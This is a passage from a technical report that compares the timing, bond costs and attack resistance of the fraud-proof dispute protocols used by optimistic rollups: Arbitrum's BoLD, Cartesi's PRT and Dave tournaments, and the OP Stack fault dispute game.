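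The nominal delay must also include the time needed to prepare each new history. In a test that Arbitrum's FAQ describes, a sub-challenge, meaning a dispute at one of the two lower levels, took about 2.5 hours on a rented server and cost about $2.50. (The laptop rate used in the previous section would give 14 days for 2^23 hashes. That rate probably includes running many instructions between one hash and the next, so it overstates the work at the lowest level.)

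### The bill grows with the number of false claims

BoLD keeps the time constant by making the honest side do more work at once. Each false root can lead to one line of disputed nodes, so with N false roots in a single-level game, the honest side's extra gas is at most

N × (k bisections + 1 proof + k + 1 updates)

The actual cost is often lower because false claims that go wrong at nearby steps share most of their line, and the honest side bisects each shared node only once. Alvarez and colleagues also proved that, apart from the root, the honest side never has to bisect or prove more nodes than the attacker has bisected. If an attacker posts a false root and then does nothing, the honest side has to make only one bisection and a few updates.

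With several levels, the honest side's work can multiply. If an attacker posts ten false roots that go wrong in ten different blocks, the honest side has to prepare ten big-step histories. If the attacker then posts ten false histories for each of those blocks, each wrong at a different big step, the honest side also needs a hundred small-step histories. With L levels and N false claims in each dispute, the honest side's computation grows in proportion to N^L. The attacker's bonds grow at the same rate, while the honest side's bonds grow in proportion to N^(L−1).

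The moves also take up space on the base layer. At Shoup's estimate of 13.3 million gas per false claim, a thousand claims would need 13.3 billion gas. With 60 million gas per block and a block every 12 seconds, the honest side would fill every block for about 44 minutes (own calculation). In practice it would take longer, because the attacker and other Ethereum users also need space, and each honest move must wait for the one before it. A thousand false roots on Arbitrum One would also require 3.6 million ETH in bonds, so an attacker there would probably run out of money before the base layer ran out of space. A chain with bonds of 1 ETH would be much more exposed. Alvarez and colleagues acknowledge that a saturated base layer could prevent honest moves from arriving in time, and say that mitigations exist, but do not describe them.

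### If the honest side cannot add computers

The time limit depends on the honest party being able to obtain computing capacity in proportion to the attack. Alvarez and colleagues require this because the honest party may have to prepare a number of replies proportional to N at once and finish them within a period that does not depend on N. The replies are independent enough to be split across more machines, but someone must have those machines ready or be able to rent them within hours.

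At Arbitrum One's current bonds, an attacker could post one false root for 3,600 ETH. They could then post, for 555 ETH each, 100 false big-step histories for the disputed block, every one wrong at a different big step. Under each of those, they could post a false small-step history for 79 ETH. The bonds total 67,000 ETH, or $134 million at Shoup's price of about $2,000 per ETH.

The honest side needs one correct big-step history and 100 correct small-step histories. If each took 2.5 hours, like the one in Arbitrum's test, a single server would need 10.5 days. With 100 servers, the job would take about five hours and cost roughly $250 (own calculations).

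The single server would fail gradually. During the first few days, some lines from the true root would stop counting because nobody had answered the rivals at the end of them. The true claim would then miss its expected date, but no false claim would have won yet. Each unanswered false history would continue to gain time. After 6.4 days, the server would have completed about sixty of the small-step histories, and a false one still in the queue could have gained enough time for its root to reach T. The contract would then confirm a false claim even though the honest party had made no incorrect move.

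Slow replies and censorship use up the same margin. If overload delays the honest side by three days on one line, the attacker needs only about 3.4 days of censorship to use up the rest. A defender that monitors the totals would see the margin shrinking and could rent more servers, but only if it already had the software, accounts and money.

For Arbitrum, capital looks like a much tighter constraint than computing. In the same attack, the honest side would have to lock up 3,600 ETH for the true root, 555 for the big-step history and 79 for each of the 100 small-step histories. The total is 12,055 ETH, or about $24 million, all of it needed within days (own calculation). Computing would cost about a hundred-thousandth of that. It would matter much more if each reply were expensive to compute.

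Arbitrum's guide advises operators of other chains to prepare for such an attack by monitoring for challenges, budgeting for extra infrastructure and counter-challenges, and rehearsing an incident response plan. The FAQ's aim of letting a laptop defend a chain applies only to the average case. Anyone can be BoLD's one honest participant, but defending against an attack as large as the one above requires access to a data centre and tens of millions of dollars.

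### Deployment on Arbitrum One and Nova

BoLD ran on the Sepolia test network from December 11, 2024. Arbitrum's token holders then voted on upgrading the two main chains, Arbitrum One and the much smaller Arbitrum Nova. Tally's *[Constitutional AIP] Activate Arbitrum BoLD + Infura Nova Validator Whitelist* records 210.66 million votes for and about 5,700 against. Turnout narrowly met the quorum of 201.55 million. Both chains switched to BoLD on February 12, 2025.

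BoLD launched on Arbitrum One and Nova, but only Arbitrum One opened its disputes to everyone. The Block's *Offchain Labs releases Arbitrum BoLD protocol on mainnet for 'permissionless validation'* (2025) presented the launch on both chains as permissionless validation, but Nova kept its list of permitted validators, and the same vote added the company Infura to it. Nova held about $46 million, against about $17 billion on Arbitrum One, according to Arbitrum's FAQ. Few people would have a reason to post a bond of 3,600 ETH on Nova, since it would be worth about 16% of everything on the chain (own calculation), while a much smaller bond would make delays cheap.

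These are the main settings on Arbitrum One:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Confirmation threshold (T) | 6.4 days |
| Minimum time between top-level claims | about 1 hour |
| Bond for a top-level claim | 3,600 ETH |
| Bond for a big-step history | 555 ETH |
| Bond for a small-step history | 79 ETH |
| Grace period for the Security Council | 2 days |
| Who may post and challenge claims | anyone who can fund the bonds |

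The FAQ also puts the challenge bonds needed to resolve a dispute fully at 1,110 ETH. This doesn't match the figures of 555 and 79 ETH elsewhere in the FAQ and in Arbitrum's guide to the economics of disputes.

Running a node that watches for false claims requires no bond. People who can't afford 3,600 ETH can pool their money in a contract that posts a claim once it holds enough. They don't have to trust each other, because the contract can back only the claim they chose. According to the FAQ, the feature for joining such pools automatically is not available yet, so defenders would have to organise a pool themselves while the clock is running.

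The 6.4-day threshold is partly an accident. L2BEAT reports that the setting dates from when the software assumed 13 seconds per Ethereum block. Blocks now take 12 seconds, so the same number of blocks takes less time. The developers planned to correct this in the BoLD upgrade, but the upgrade did not include the correction. If each of the 72 moves and 71 timer updates on the longest line took five minutes, and the two lower-level histories took 2.5 hours each, the nominal delay would be about 17 hours. That would leave room for about 5.7 days of censorship (own calculation), less than the week designers usually assume.

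Arbitrum's *Overview of BoLD* gives the maximum length of a dispute as the sum of two challenge periods, two days in which the Security Council (a group with emergency powers over the chain) can intervene, and a small allowance for computation, which is about 14.8 days in total (own calculation). Elsewhere it describes challenges as ending within 6.4 days, which can be roughly right only when nobody censors the honest side.

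There is little public evidence of how BoLD performs in a real attack. Arbitrum's documentation replays one dispute move by move, but it took place on Sepolia, a test network whose ETH has no value. Arbitrum's technical and economic guides to BoLD describe no dispute on Arbitrum One or Nova, but they are not logs of disputes, so this is only weak evidence that none has happened. The Sepolia dispute shows that the contracts can take a dispute through all three levels, but not whether defenders could obtain thousands of ETH and a hundred servers within a week.

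Arbitrum recommends that other chains adopt BoLD but keep a list of permitted validators, and it does not endorse open participation with settings that differ from those on Arbitrum One. A chain with such a list still benefits from BoLD, because the time limit also stops a permitted validator from delaying withdrawals indefinitely.

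## Settling claims by tournament: Cartesi's PRT and Dave

BoLD settles a dispute in about two weeks because the honest party answers every false claim at once, which in a large attack can take a hundred servers and tens of millions of dollars. A tournament spreads the work over several rounds. False claims eliminate one another, so the honest party faces only a few of them and never needs much money or hardware at one time, but withdrawals have to wait for the last round. Cartesi's first tournament, PRT, could take months to finish, and its researchers designed a second, Dave, to cut that to a few weeks.

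### One match at a time

*Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (Nehab and Teixeira, 2022) introduced the first design, PRT. Each player posts a history commitment, and the contract groups players with the same commitment into a team. It then pairs the teams for a round of matches. Each match is an ordinary bisection in which any member can make the team's next move. The contract eliminates a team if it loses its match or if none of its members moves before the deadline. The winners go on to the next round, and the last remaining team's claim is the result.

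With eight false claims and the true one, successive rounds reduce the number of claims from nine to five, three, two and one. A claim without an opponent advances automatically. The honest party plays at most four matches, one after another, and never faces the remaining false claims. It plays at most ten matches against a thousand false claims and at most twenty against a million, while the attacker's costs grow in proportion to the number of false claims.

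The tournament relies on history commitments. If claims fixed only the final state, teammates could disagree about the steps in between. Nehab and Teixeira found that, in the worst case, colluding teammates could then force the honest party to prove every step.

To test the design, Nehab and Teixeira wrote a referee program and gave it a dispute over the electricity bills of 100 households, a computation of about 10.2 billion instructions running under Linux. One honest player beat 300 dishonest ones, which had tampered with the meter readings or the results at different points. The tournament took 128 minutes with all 301 players on one 48-core machine. They estimate that it would take nine rounds of about eight minutes, or 72 minutes, if each player had its own processor core. The test did not involve a blockchain, so it measured computing time and left out the waiting that censorship makes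 necessary, which accounts for nearly all of the delay on a blockchain.

### How PRT can take 27 weeks

PRT has deadlines, but Nehab and Teixeira did not model censorship or say how clocks should work from one round to the next. Alvarez and colleagues, who designed BoLD, supplied a timing scheme to compare the two protocols, so the delays below are a competitor's estimates. The scheme is fairly generous to PRT because it gives each claim one chess clock for the whole tournament instead of a new one for every match.

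Suppose the challenge period is one week and there are eight false claims. In each round, the attacker can let one false claim run down its clock for a week and then lose to another false claim, which saves its own clock for later. The four rounds take four weeks. The attacker can also censor honest moves for up to a week in total, so the limit is five weeks. With N false claims, the general formula is

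delay = 1 + log₂(1 + N) challenge periods

with the logarithm rounded up. BoLD would take at most two weeks against the same eight claims, or one week without censorship.

PRT also needs several levels to keep the hashing manageable. A match at the coarse level cannot end until the players have held a whole tournament over the disputed block, so the rounds multiply:

| Levels | False claims in each tournament | Delay without censorship | Delay with one false claim fewer in each |
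|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 weeks (5 with censorship) | 3 weeks (4 with censorship) |
| 2 | 8 | 4 × 4 = 16 weeks | 3 × 3 = 9 weeks |
| 3 | 4 | 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 weeks | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 weeks |

The last column was calculated for this report. Alvarez and colleagues chose numbers of claims just large enough to require an extra round, which makes the delay much longer when there are several levels. An attacker can also choose the number of claims, so designers have to plan for the higher figures, but these figures make the delay seem to grow faster than it usually does.

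According to Alvarez and colleagues, both of the longer attacks would need fewer than 80 bonds. At 1 ETH per bond and Shoup's ETH price, that is at most $160,000 (own calculation). Alvarez and colleagues saw no practical way to configure PRT, because a single level required too much hashing and more levels took too long.

Cartesi's researchers largely agreed about the delays. Coutinho listed PRT among three designs that Sybil attacks could undermine in different ways. Nehab and colleagues wrote that PRT is slow because every round has to allow for the whole censorship budget again, even though the attacker can spend it only once.

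### Dave's short rounds

Nehab and colleagues allow only two hours for all the moves in a Dave match, including making the proof at the end. A tournament that pairs off about a million claims takes 20 rounds, so without censorship it would last 40 hours (own calculation). PRT rounds have to last a week because losing one is final, and the contract must therefore wait out the whole censorship budget before it eliminates a claim whose defender hasn't moved.

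In Dave, a claim stays in the dispute until it has lost K rounds. One unfair loss does the true claim no lasting harm, so the contract doesn't need to wait a week before declaring a loser. Each round goes as follows:

1. The contract sorts the surviving claims by how many rounds they have lost, starting with the fewest, and divides the list into groups of G. The last group may be smaller.
2. Every claim plays every other claim in its group at the same time.
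3. A claim that wins all its matches wins the group. Every other claim in the group adds one loss to its count. A claim that is alone in its group wins automatically.
4. The contract removes any claim that has lost K rounds. If more than one claim is left, it forms new groups and starts another round.

Nehab and colleagues recommend groups of four, so the honest party plays three matches at once, however many false claims there are. In each match, a side's clock starts with one hour for its moves and a grace period of eight hours. A round has to be long enough for both clocks to run out:

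round = 2 hours for moves + 2 × 8 hours of grace = 18 hours

This length is fixed, so the next round doesn't begin early even if every match is over within an hour.

Dave has only one level because its steps are large and a validity proof settles the last step. A claim that loses to such a proof still receives only one loss. The contract could safely remove the claim instead, but Nehab and colleagues found that this would not improve the worst case, because an attacker who wants delay will let its clocks run out and never reach the proof.

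### How the true claim survives censorship

The number of losses allowed comes from dividing the censorship budget by the grace period:

K = 168 hours ÷ 8 hours = 21

To make the true claim lose a round, the attacker must censor honest moves for at least the eight-hour grace period. If it does this in each of the first 20 rounds, the true claim loses all 20 and the attacker uses at least 160 of its 168 hours. The true claim is still in the dispute and will win its remaining rounds once the attacker has less than eight hours of censorship left.

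Continuous censorship is less effective, because much of it happens after the true claim has already lost the round. A week of it could make the true claim lose at most ten rounds (own calculation).

The margin is very thin, however, because the attacker's last eight hours are just enough for a 21st loss. Nehab and colleagues remove a claim when its count reaches K, but elsewhere they say only a claim with more than K losses is certain to be dishonest or badly defended. Their delay figures assume that the true claim loses at most 20 rounds. A designer who wants to withstand a full seven days of censorship should probably require 22 losses before removing a claim. If an attacker can censor for much longer than the budget, it can eliminate the true claim, as it could in BoLD or PRT.

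### Why the attacker must not choose the groups

Giving claims several chances could easily have made disputes longer. Sorting the claims by their losses prevents most of this.

Take a small dispute with seven false claims and the true one, played in pairs, in which a claim leaves after three losses. Nobody censors the honest party, so the true claim never loses. The table shows how many claims have each number of losses (own calculation):

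| After round | No losses | One loss | Two losses | Claims left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After the third round, every false claim has at least one loss. The attacker cannot save any of them unbeaten for later rounds, because claims with no losses have to play each other and at least one claim in every pair loses.

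If the attacker could choose the pairs, it would make the same four false claims lose three rounds in a row. In each round, one of the four would lose to the true claim and the other three to false claims. After three rounds these four would be eliminated, and the other three false claims would have no losses. The attacker would then sacrifice two of those over the next three rounds, and eliminating the last one would take three more. The dispute would last nine rounds instead of seven.

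In a dispute with 2^20 claims (about a million) in pairs and K at 21, an attacker who chose the pairs could make each halving of the field take 21 rounds. The twenty halvings would take 420 rounds, or 315 days at 18 hours per round. For the same settings with the contract sorting the claims, Nehab and colleagues calculated a worst case of 82 rounds, or about 62 days (own calculations). Their formula for an attacker who controls the pairs gives a shorter delay of about 155 days, because it allows only one challenge period and one round for each halving. By either estimate, Dave without its sorting rule would be about as slow as a single-level PRT tournament, or slower.

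The attacker still has some influence. Claims with the same count don't always divide evenly into groups, so some groups mix claims with different counts. In those groups, the attacker can decide which of its own claims wins.

### What the proof guarantees and what the search found

Nehab and colleagues proved that a dispute over N claims always takes fewer than

13K + log_G(N) + 2√(K × log_G(N)) rounds

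where log_G(N) is roughly how many times N can be divided by G before only one claim is left. An attacker who controlled the groups could make the delay grow with K multiplied by a logarithm of N. Here, the largest terms are added together.

The first part of the proof limits how many claims can remain at each loss count. In a group of four claims with equal loss counts, one keeps its count and the other three each gain a loss, which brings them closer to removal, so claims with few losses soon become rare. After at most 4K + log_G(N) + 2√(K × log_G(N)) rounds, no more than 4k + 1 claims can have exactly k losses, for any k below K. The rest of the proof shows that it takes at most another 9K rounds to settle the remaining claims.

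For 2^20 claims at the recommended setting, the formula gives 312 rounds, or 234 days (own calculation). That would be unacceptable for a rollup, but Nehab and colleagues believe real disputes would be much shorter. To find the true worst case, they wrote a program that tried every choice an attacker could make in the mixed groups. A round can have up to K − 1 mixed groups, which allows up to 2,048 outcomes when K is 12, so the program could search only fairly small disputes. It covered groups of two, three, five and nine, values of K from 9 to 12, and up to 4,096 claims.

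In every case, one simple strategy delayed the result at least as long as any other. In each mixed group, the attacker saves the claim with the fewest losses, unless this would end the dispute and another choice would not. The delays Nehab and colleagues published come from calculating how long this strategy would last in much larger disputes.

The program did not search the recommended setting, which has groups of four and K at 21, and the disputes of most interest have far more than 4,096 claims. The strategy is probably still the best there, because it won in every case the program searched and nothing obvious changes as the numbers grow. But the short delays depend on that assumption, and the proven limit is more than six times as long.

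### A dispute over a million claims

At the recommended setting, the strategy keeps a dispute over 2^20 claims going for 47 rounds if the attacker does not censor anyone:

47 × 18 hours = 846 hours = 35.25 days

If the attacker uses its whole censorship budget, it can make the true claim lose 20 rounds, and the dispute takes 67 rounds:

67 × 18 hours = 1,206 hours = 50.25 days

The paper's table of dispute times has one column for rounds and two for durations, so it lists 67 rounds beside both 35.25 and 50.25 days. The 67 rounds apply only to the longer duration. Elsewhere, the paper lists 47 rounds for the same number of claims, group size and K, which fits its estimate that the honest party would spend about 7 ETH on gas.

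The table below gives the correct number of rounds for each duration. The first row and the cost of the attacker's bonds, at the suggested 3 ETH each, are this report's own calculations.

| Claims | Attacker's bonds (ETH) | Rounds without censorship | Days | Rounds with full censorship | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 21 | 15.75 | 41 | 30.75 |
| 16 | about 48 | 29 | 21.75 | 49 | 36.75 |
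| 256 | about 770 | 36 | 27 | 56 | 42 |
| 4,096 | about 12,300 | 40 | 30 | 60 | 45 |
| 65,536 | about 197,000 | 44 | 33 | 64 | 48 |
| 2^20 | about 3.1 million | 47 | 35.25 | 67 | 50.25 |

Multiplying the attacker's bonds by 16 adds only about three or four rounds in most of the table, so large attacks buy very little extra delay for the money. The first false claim buys far more, since 3 ETH keeps the dispute open for more than two weeks.

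Larger groups shorten the dispute but increase the honest party's peak load. If the designers chose the best grace period for each group size, an uncensored dispute over 2^20 claims would take 56 days with groups of two, 34 with groups of four and 26 with groups of eight. The honest party would play one, three or seven matches at once, respectively. The grace period matters much less. For groups of four, the best grace period is 4.7 hours, and using it instead of eight hours shortens the dispute by less than two days.

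The time for moves matters more because every round must include it. Adding an hour to each round makes the 47-round dispute almost two days longer (own calculation), so Dave works best when players can compute their replies and proofs quickly.

### Does Dave finish in two to five challenge periods?

*The Dave Fraud-Proof Algorithm*, a forum post presenting the design, promises a result within two to five challenge periods "for any realistic number of Sybils". It considers an attacker who burns 1 million ETH, which pays for about 333,000 false claims at 3 ETH each. Without censorship, the dispute would last 33 to 35 days (own calculation). With a challenge period of one week, that is barely within the promised maximum of 35 days.

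It does not hold if the attacker can also censor. Sixteen claims are then enough to push the dispute past five weeks, and 2^20 claims take more than seven. In the example above, censorship adds 15 days, which is as long as an entire BoLD dispute. Eight hours of censorship can waste a whole 18-hour round, so 160 hours cause 360 hours of delay. In BoLD, an hour of censorship causes at most about an hour of delay. Nehab and colleagues chose their settings for the uncensored case because censorship is expensive and difficult and, in their view, adds little delay.

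BoLD's two-week limit includes a week of censorship, so the fair comparison is with Dave's 50 days. Dave is still much faster than single-level PRT, which would take about 21 weeks with the same number of claims and the same censorship, according to the formula of Alvarez and colleagues.

These durations also count from the first round, which may not start immediately. Players can post claims at any time during the first week, and rounds begin once there are two different claims. An attacker could apparently leave the true claim unopposed until the week was almost over and then post all its false claims. Measured from the time of the true claim, the dispute over 2^20 claims would then take about 42 days without censorship and 57 with it (own calculation), or six to eight challenge periods. If the false claims arrive on the first day, the first week of rounds overlaps with the week that withdrawals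 would have had to wait anyway.

Dave is weakest in small disputes. With groups of four, up to three false claims can all share a group with the true one and lose every round, but each must lose 21 times to be eliminated, which takes 15.75 days. If nobody censored the honest party, a single-level PRT tournament would eliminate one false claim in a week and three in two weeks. Nehab and colleagues suggest that Cartesi could run both algorithms side by side and accept whichever result came first.

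### Rounds of ten hours

Nehab and colleagues also propose a faster version of Dave that measures lost time instead of counting lost rounds. Each claim still has an hour for its moves in every match. If a claim takes longer, the contract adds the extra time from its slowest match in the round to the claim's running total. The contract groups claims with similar totals and removes a claim when its total passes seven days.

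An honest claim's recorded time grows only while an attacker is censoring its defenders, so it cannot pass seven days unless the attacker exceeds the censorship budget. A match also no longer has to finish within its round, because the contract can record the time each side has used so far. The round therefore needs only one grace period and lasts 10 hours instead of 18.

If the number of rounds stays the same, a dispute over 2^20 claims would take just under 20 days without censorship and 28 days with it. A dispute over 2^32 claims would take 32 days with censorship, so this version would stay within the promised five challenge periods if the false claims arrived early. But Nehab and colleagues have neither a proof nor an exhaustive search for this version. They conjecture that the attacker's best strategy is the same as in the original version, and recommend the question for future research.

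Shoup assumed these ten-hour rounds when estimating that a single false claim adds 1.75 days to the normal wait. Shoup also calculated that eight false claims would keep the dispute going for 12 days. In the version of Dave with a proven limit, rounds last 18 hours and one false claim adds 8.75 days, five times Shoup's estimate. The interest that users lose in a bank run would also be about five times as high (this report's calculation), so a 3 ETH bond would do even less to deter somebody who wants only to cause delay.

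### Between a tournament and BoLD

Alvarez and colleagues propose a hybrid tournament in which each match is a small BoLD game among m claims. The hybrid is PRT when m is two and BoLD when m includes all the claims. A designer can choose a value in between to trade time against peak load.

The hybrid allows for censorship only once. New rounds open at fixed times, one challenge period plus one nominal delay apart. If censorship makes the honest party late in finishing a round, it joins the next one after its opponents have started. Alvarez and colleagues argue that this is safe because the attacker gains nothing by censoring early. It could have saved the same hours and used them to hold up the honest party at the start of the next round, with the same effect. By repeating the argument, they can treat all the censorship as if it happened in the last round. The longest delay is then

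(rounds − 1) × (challenge period + nominal delay) + 2 × challenge period

Losing a round is still final, so each round must last more than a week. The hybrid has fewer but longer rounds than Dave.

The table applies the formula to 2^20 claims, with a nominal delay of six hours and a challenge period of seven days and six hours (own calculations). The delays include a week of censorship.

| Claims in each match | Rounds | False claims to face at once | False claims to face in total | Longest delay |
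|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (PRT) | 20 | 1 | 20 | 157 days |
| 4 | 10 | 3 | 30 | 82 days |
| 32 | 4 | 31 | 124 | 37 days |
| 1,024 | 2 | 1,023 | 2,046 | 22 days |
| all (BoLD) | 1 | about 1 million | about 1 million | 14.5 days |

In Dave, the honest party would face three false claims at once and play at most 201 matches, and the dispute would take up to 50 days. For a defender who can handle only three opponents at a time, Dave is much faster than the hybrid. A defender who can handle 31 would do better with the hybrid, which saves about two weeks and requires fewer matches in total. Thirty-one opponents at once is not many for a company that runs a rollup, but it could be too many for somebody with one computer.

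These figures assume a single level. Alvarez and colleagues considered a single level impractical because of the hashing, but left the multi-level hybrid for future work. Dave's large steps, with a validity proof for the last one, could solve the hashing problem for the hybrid too. Nehab and colleagues note that the same technique would give both BoLD and PRT a single level, and suggest that Dave could use BoLD's timers if Dave's groups became larger. Both teams have thus proposed combining parts of the two designs, but the combination still lacks a full analysis.

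Shoup describes another variant, "single round Dave", which keeps BoLD's single round but replaces the shared graph with separate one-on-one matches. It is equivalent to Dave with one round and no limit on the number of matches. It has BoLD's short delay, and each match costs the honest party about 0.08 ETH in gas instead of 1.3 ETH, mainly because the contract writes less data to new storage. The honest party would still have to play all the matches at once.

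Rounds also let the honest party spend its winnings from one round on the next. *BATTLE for Bitcoin* (2025) builds a protocol for Bitcoin bridges around this idea. Rival claims first eliminate one another in a bracket, and the surviving claim then faces all the registered challengers. The winner of each dispute receives part of the loser's bond and can use it immediately in the next round. An honest claimant therefore needs the same amount of capital however many opponents it faces, though the dispute takes longer with more opponents.

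### What Cartesi has deployed

Cartesi uses the name Dave both for the algorithm described above and for its whole fraud-proof system, including the contracts and the software that players run. According to *Dave — Cartesi's fraud-proof system*, a post on Cartesi's governance forum, that system is based on PRT. A rollup that runs on "Dave" may therefore be using PRT, the older tournament, in which one lost match eliminates a claim and each extra level multiplies the delay.

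In August 2026, the *fraud proofs* page of Cartesi's developer documentation listed PRT and Dave as mechanisms in its software stack. Cartesi has also published the referee contracts, a reference program for players and a simpler one for testing. These support one-off computations as well as rollups. This is good evidence that Cartesi has working tournament software, but not that Dave, the newer algorithm, protects anyone's deposits.

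A rollup's referee contract shows which delays apply to it. If the contract removes a claim after one lost match, the estimates for PRT apply. If it stores each claim's count of lost rounds and sorts the claims by that count, the rollup uses the Dave algorithm, and the contract's grace period and group size determine how long a dispute can last.

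## Open claim trees with a bond on every move: the OP Stack game

The OP Stack is the software behind Optimism and a family of related rollups. Its dispute game is closer to BoLD than to a tournament, because anyone may answer any claim at any time and the honest side must handle all the false claims at once. However, a top-level claim on Arbitrum One needs a bond of 3,600 ETH, while challenging a false claim on an OP Stack chain needs about 0.09 ETH. Each later move needs a bond about 9.5% larger than the one before it, up to 60 ETH for the last, so both the attacker and the honest side have to put up more money the further a dispute goes.

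### Attack and defend

A game begins when somebody posts a root claim, which is an output root, a hash of the rollup's state after a particular block. Every other claim responds to an earlier one. Base, which used the game until 2026, publishes a specification that gives each claim a position in a binary tree. The position determines which state the claim is about.

A player can answer a claim with an attack or a defence. An attack rejects the claim's hash and posts a hash for an earlier state. A defence accepts the hash, places the disagreement after it and posts a hash for a later state. Despite its name, a defence is also a move against the claim it answers. If the root is position 1, an attack on position n goes to position 2n, and a defence goes to position 2(n + 1).

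Suppose Mallory posts a false root for a computation of 16 steps, and her version goes wrong at step 11. Alice, who is honest, challenges it:

| Depth | Player | Move | Position | State claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Mallory | root claim | 1 | 16 (false) |
| 1 | Alice | attack | 2 | 8 (true) |
| 2 | Mallory | defend | 6 | 12 (false) |
| 3 | Alice | attack | 12 | 10 (true) |
| 4 | Mallory | defend | 26 | 11 (false) |

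Nobody can bisect any further, so Alice has the contract run step 11 from state 10. The result does not match Mallory's hash.

The contract then works out the result from the bottom of the tree up. A claim falls if any answer to it stands. Alice's step defeats Mallory's claim about state 11, so no answer to Alice's claim about state 10 stands. That claim therefore stands and defeats Mallory's claim about state 12. As a result, Alice's claim about state 8 stands and defeats the root.

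L2BEAT points out that an accomplice can still follow a true claim with false midpoints, because each claim commits to a single state and not to the history behind it. This does much less harm than in Arbitrum's first protocols. If Mallory attacks a true root and her accomplice gives a false answer, Alice can post the correct answer beside his, and one surviving answer defeats the attack.

Single-state claims also save a lot of hashing, since a player needs only the hash of the state in question. But an attacker can answer one honest claim with any number of false ones, at any depth. A false root in a single-level BoLD game leads the honest side down only one line of disputed nodes, whereas in this game many new branches can start from every honest claim.

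The real tree has 73 levels below the root, according to Optimism's *Fault proofs reference*. Down to depth 30, claims are output roots that narrow the dispute to one block. From depth 31, claims are about the state of a virtual machine as it processes that block. The claim at depth 31 covers the whole block, and 42 more halvings are enough to find one instruction among about 4.4 trillion (own calculation).

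### Clocks that refill

Each side has 3.5 days. A claim inherits its clock from its grandparent, the last claim that the same side made on that branch, so each branch keeps its own pair of clocks. *The game's afoot* (clabby, 2023), an early account of the design, adds the two allowances to get a seven-day game.

The game therefore tolerates at most about 3.5 days of censorship, half of the one week that designers usually assume. If an attacker kept every honest move off the base layer for that long, a false root would win unless the people who can cancel the result stepped in.

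The two allowances no longer set the maximum length, because the contract adds time to a clock that has nearly run out. When a player moves with little time left, that player's side gets a minimum time for its next reply on the branch. (Optimism's reference describes the extra time as going to "the responder", which sounds like the opponent, but under Base's specification it goes to the potential grandchild of the new claim, which belongs to the side that just moved.) The minimum is normally three hours. It is six hours when the next reply will be the first about the virtual machine, because the player has to run the program for the disputed block. Before the final step it is 27 hours, because the step may need a large piece of data that has its own 24-hour challenge window.

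Suppose Alice posts a true root and always replies at once, while Mallory attacks it and always moves at the last moment. Mallory waits 3.5 days before her first move. She then makes 36 more, with three hours for each except one, for which she has six. These take 111 hours. Alice refutes the last claim immediately, but the contract keeps it open to further answers until the clock on Alice's side runs out, which takes another 3.5 days:

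3.5 days + 111 hours + 3.5 days = 11.6 days

The game takes longest if both sides move at the last moment:

(2 × 3.5 days) + (70 × 3 hours) + 6 hours + 27 hours = 17.1 days

Mallory could bring this about by censoring Alice for a total of nine days. She could also do it without any censorship, by opening a side branch and playing both sides of it herself, since the root cannot resolve until every branch has. This would mean locking up as much as 691 ETH, but L2BEAT notes that Sybils can potentially play each other at no cost, because the winner takes the loser's whole bond. Mallory would lose money only where somebody else answered one of her false claims and won. Extra branches do not lengthen the game any further, because their clocks run at the same time. (The durations here are own calculations from the current settings.)

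The first few days of delay cost Mallory about 0.09 ETH. If she attacks a true root just before the 3.5 days are up and then does nothing, the root cannot resolve until day seven, however fast Alice replies.

This matters less than it might because proposals on an OP Stack chain are independent of each other, so users can exit through a later one if an attacker delays an earlier one, as L2BEAT explains. They would have to prove their withdrawal again, which starts a new seven-day wait. To slow everyone down, Mallory would have to attack every proposal. Optimism's proposals arrived about once an hour in 2024, according to the forum discussion of *Upgrade Proposal #10* by Mofi, an engineer at OP Labs, which develops the OP Stack. At that rate the attack would cost only about 2.1 ETH a day, and each withdrawal would take 10.5 days instead of seven, counting the 3.5 days that the bridge waits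 after every game (own calculation).

### From 0.08 ETH to 60 ETH

Optimism's *Bond Incentives* gives the bond for a move at depth d as

bond = 400,000 gas × 1.09493^d × 200 gwei

where a gwei is a billionth of an ETH. The designers wanted each bond to cover the cost of answering the move, and they worked out that cost at the two ends of the tree. At the top, 400,000 gas is about twice the cost of a reply. At the bottom, the final step may need outside data that is too large for one transaction, and a player has to stream it to the base layer in pieces. They set the last bond at 300 million gas, about twice the cost of doing this for the largest permitted piece of data.

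The multiplier connects these two figures in 73 equal steps:

(300,000,000 ÷ 400,000)^(1/73) = 750^(1/73) = 1.09493

At 200 gwei, 400,000 gas comes to 0.08 ETH and 300 million gas comes to 60 ETH. Optimism wrote this schedule for the launch in 2024, and its current reference still gives a maximum depth of 73 and the same bonds at both ends. The figures for the depths in between are own calculations:

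| Depth | Gas covered | Bond (ETH) | Total of all bonds below the root (ETH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400,000 | 0.08 | – |
| 10 | 1 million | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| 30 | 6 million | 1.2 | 13 |
| 50 | 37 million | 7.5 | 85 |
| 70 | 229 million | 46 | 526 |
| 73 | 300 million | 60 | 691 |

The two sides together post only about 13 ETH in bonds to find the disputed block. They post most of the money while searching for the disputed instruction, including about 210 ETH in the last four moves.

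The cost of replying to a move explains the size of the bond at the shallowest and deepest levels, but not in between. A move at depth 50 requires roughly the same work from the contract as a move at depth 10, yet its bond is about 38 times as large. The smooth curve between the two ends is a convenience, although it does make long disputes expensive for an attacker who expects to lose.

The formula assumes a fixed gas price. The bonds at the two ends are about double the cost of a reply, so they would no longer cover it if fees rose above roughly 400 gwei (own calculation). Optimism's remedy is to switch the chain to a new version of the game that assumes a higher gas price.

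### Twelve claims at depth 72

Each reply needs a bond 9.5% larger than that of the claim it answers. An attacker who opens many branches near the bottom of the claim tree can therefore force the honest side to raise large sums quickly.

Suppose Mallory posts a false root and plays one branch to the bottom against Alice. Mallory's moves require about 330 ETH in bonds and Alice's require 361. Mallory then posts eleven more false claims at depth 72, all answering the same claim of Alice's and each with a different hash. Each requires a bond of 54.8 ETH, and Alice has to answer each with a claim at depth 73, which requires a bond of 60 ETH.

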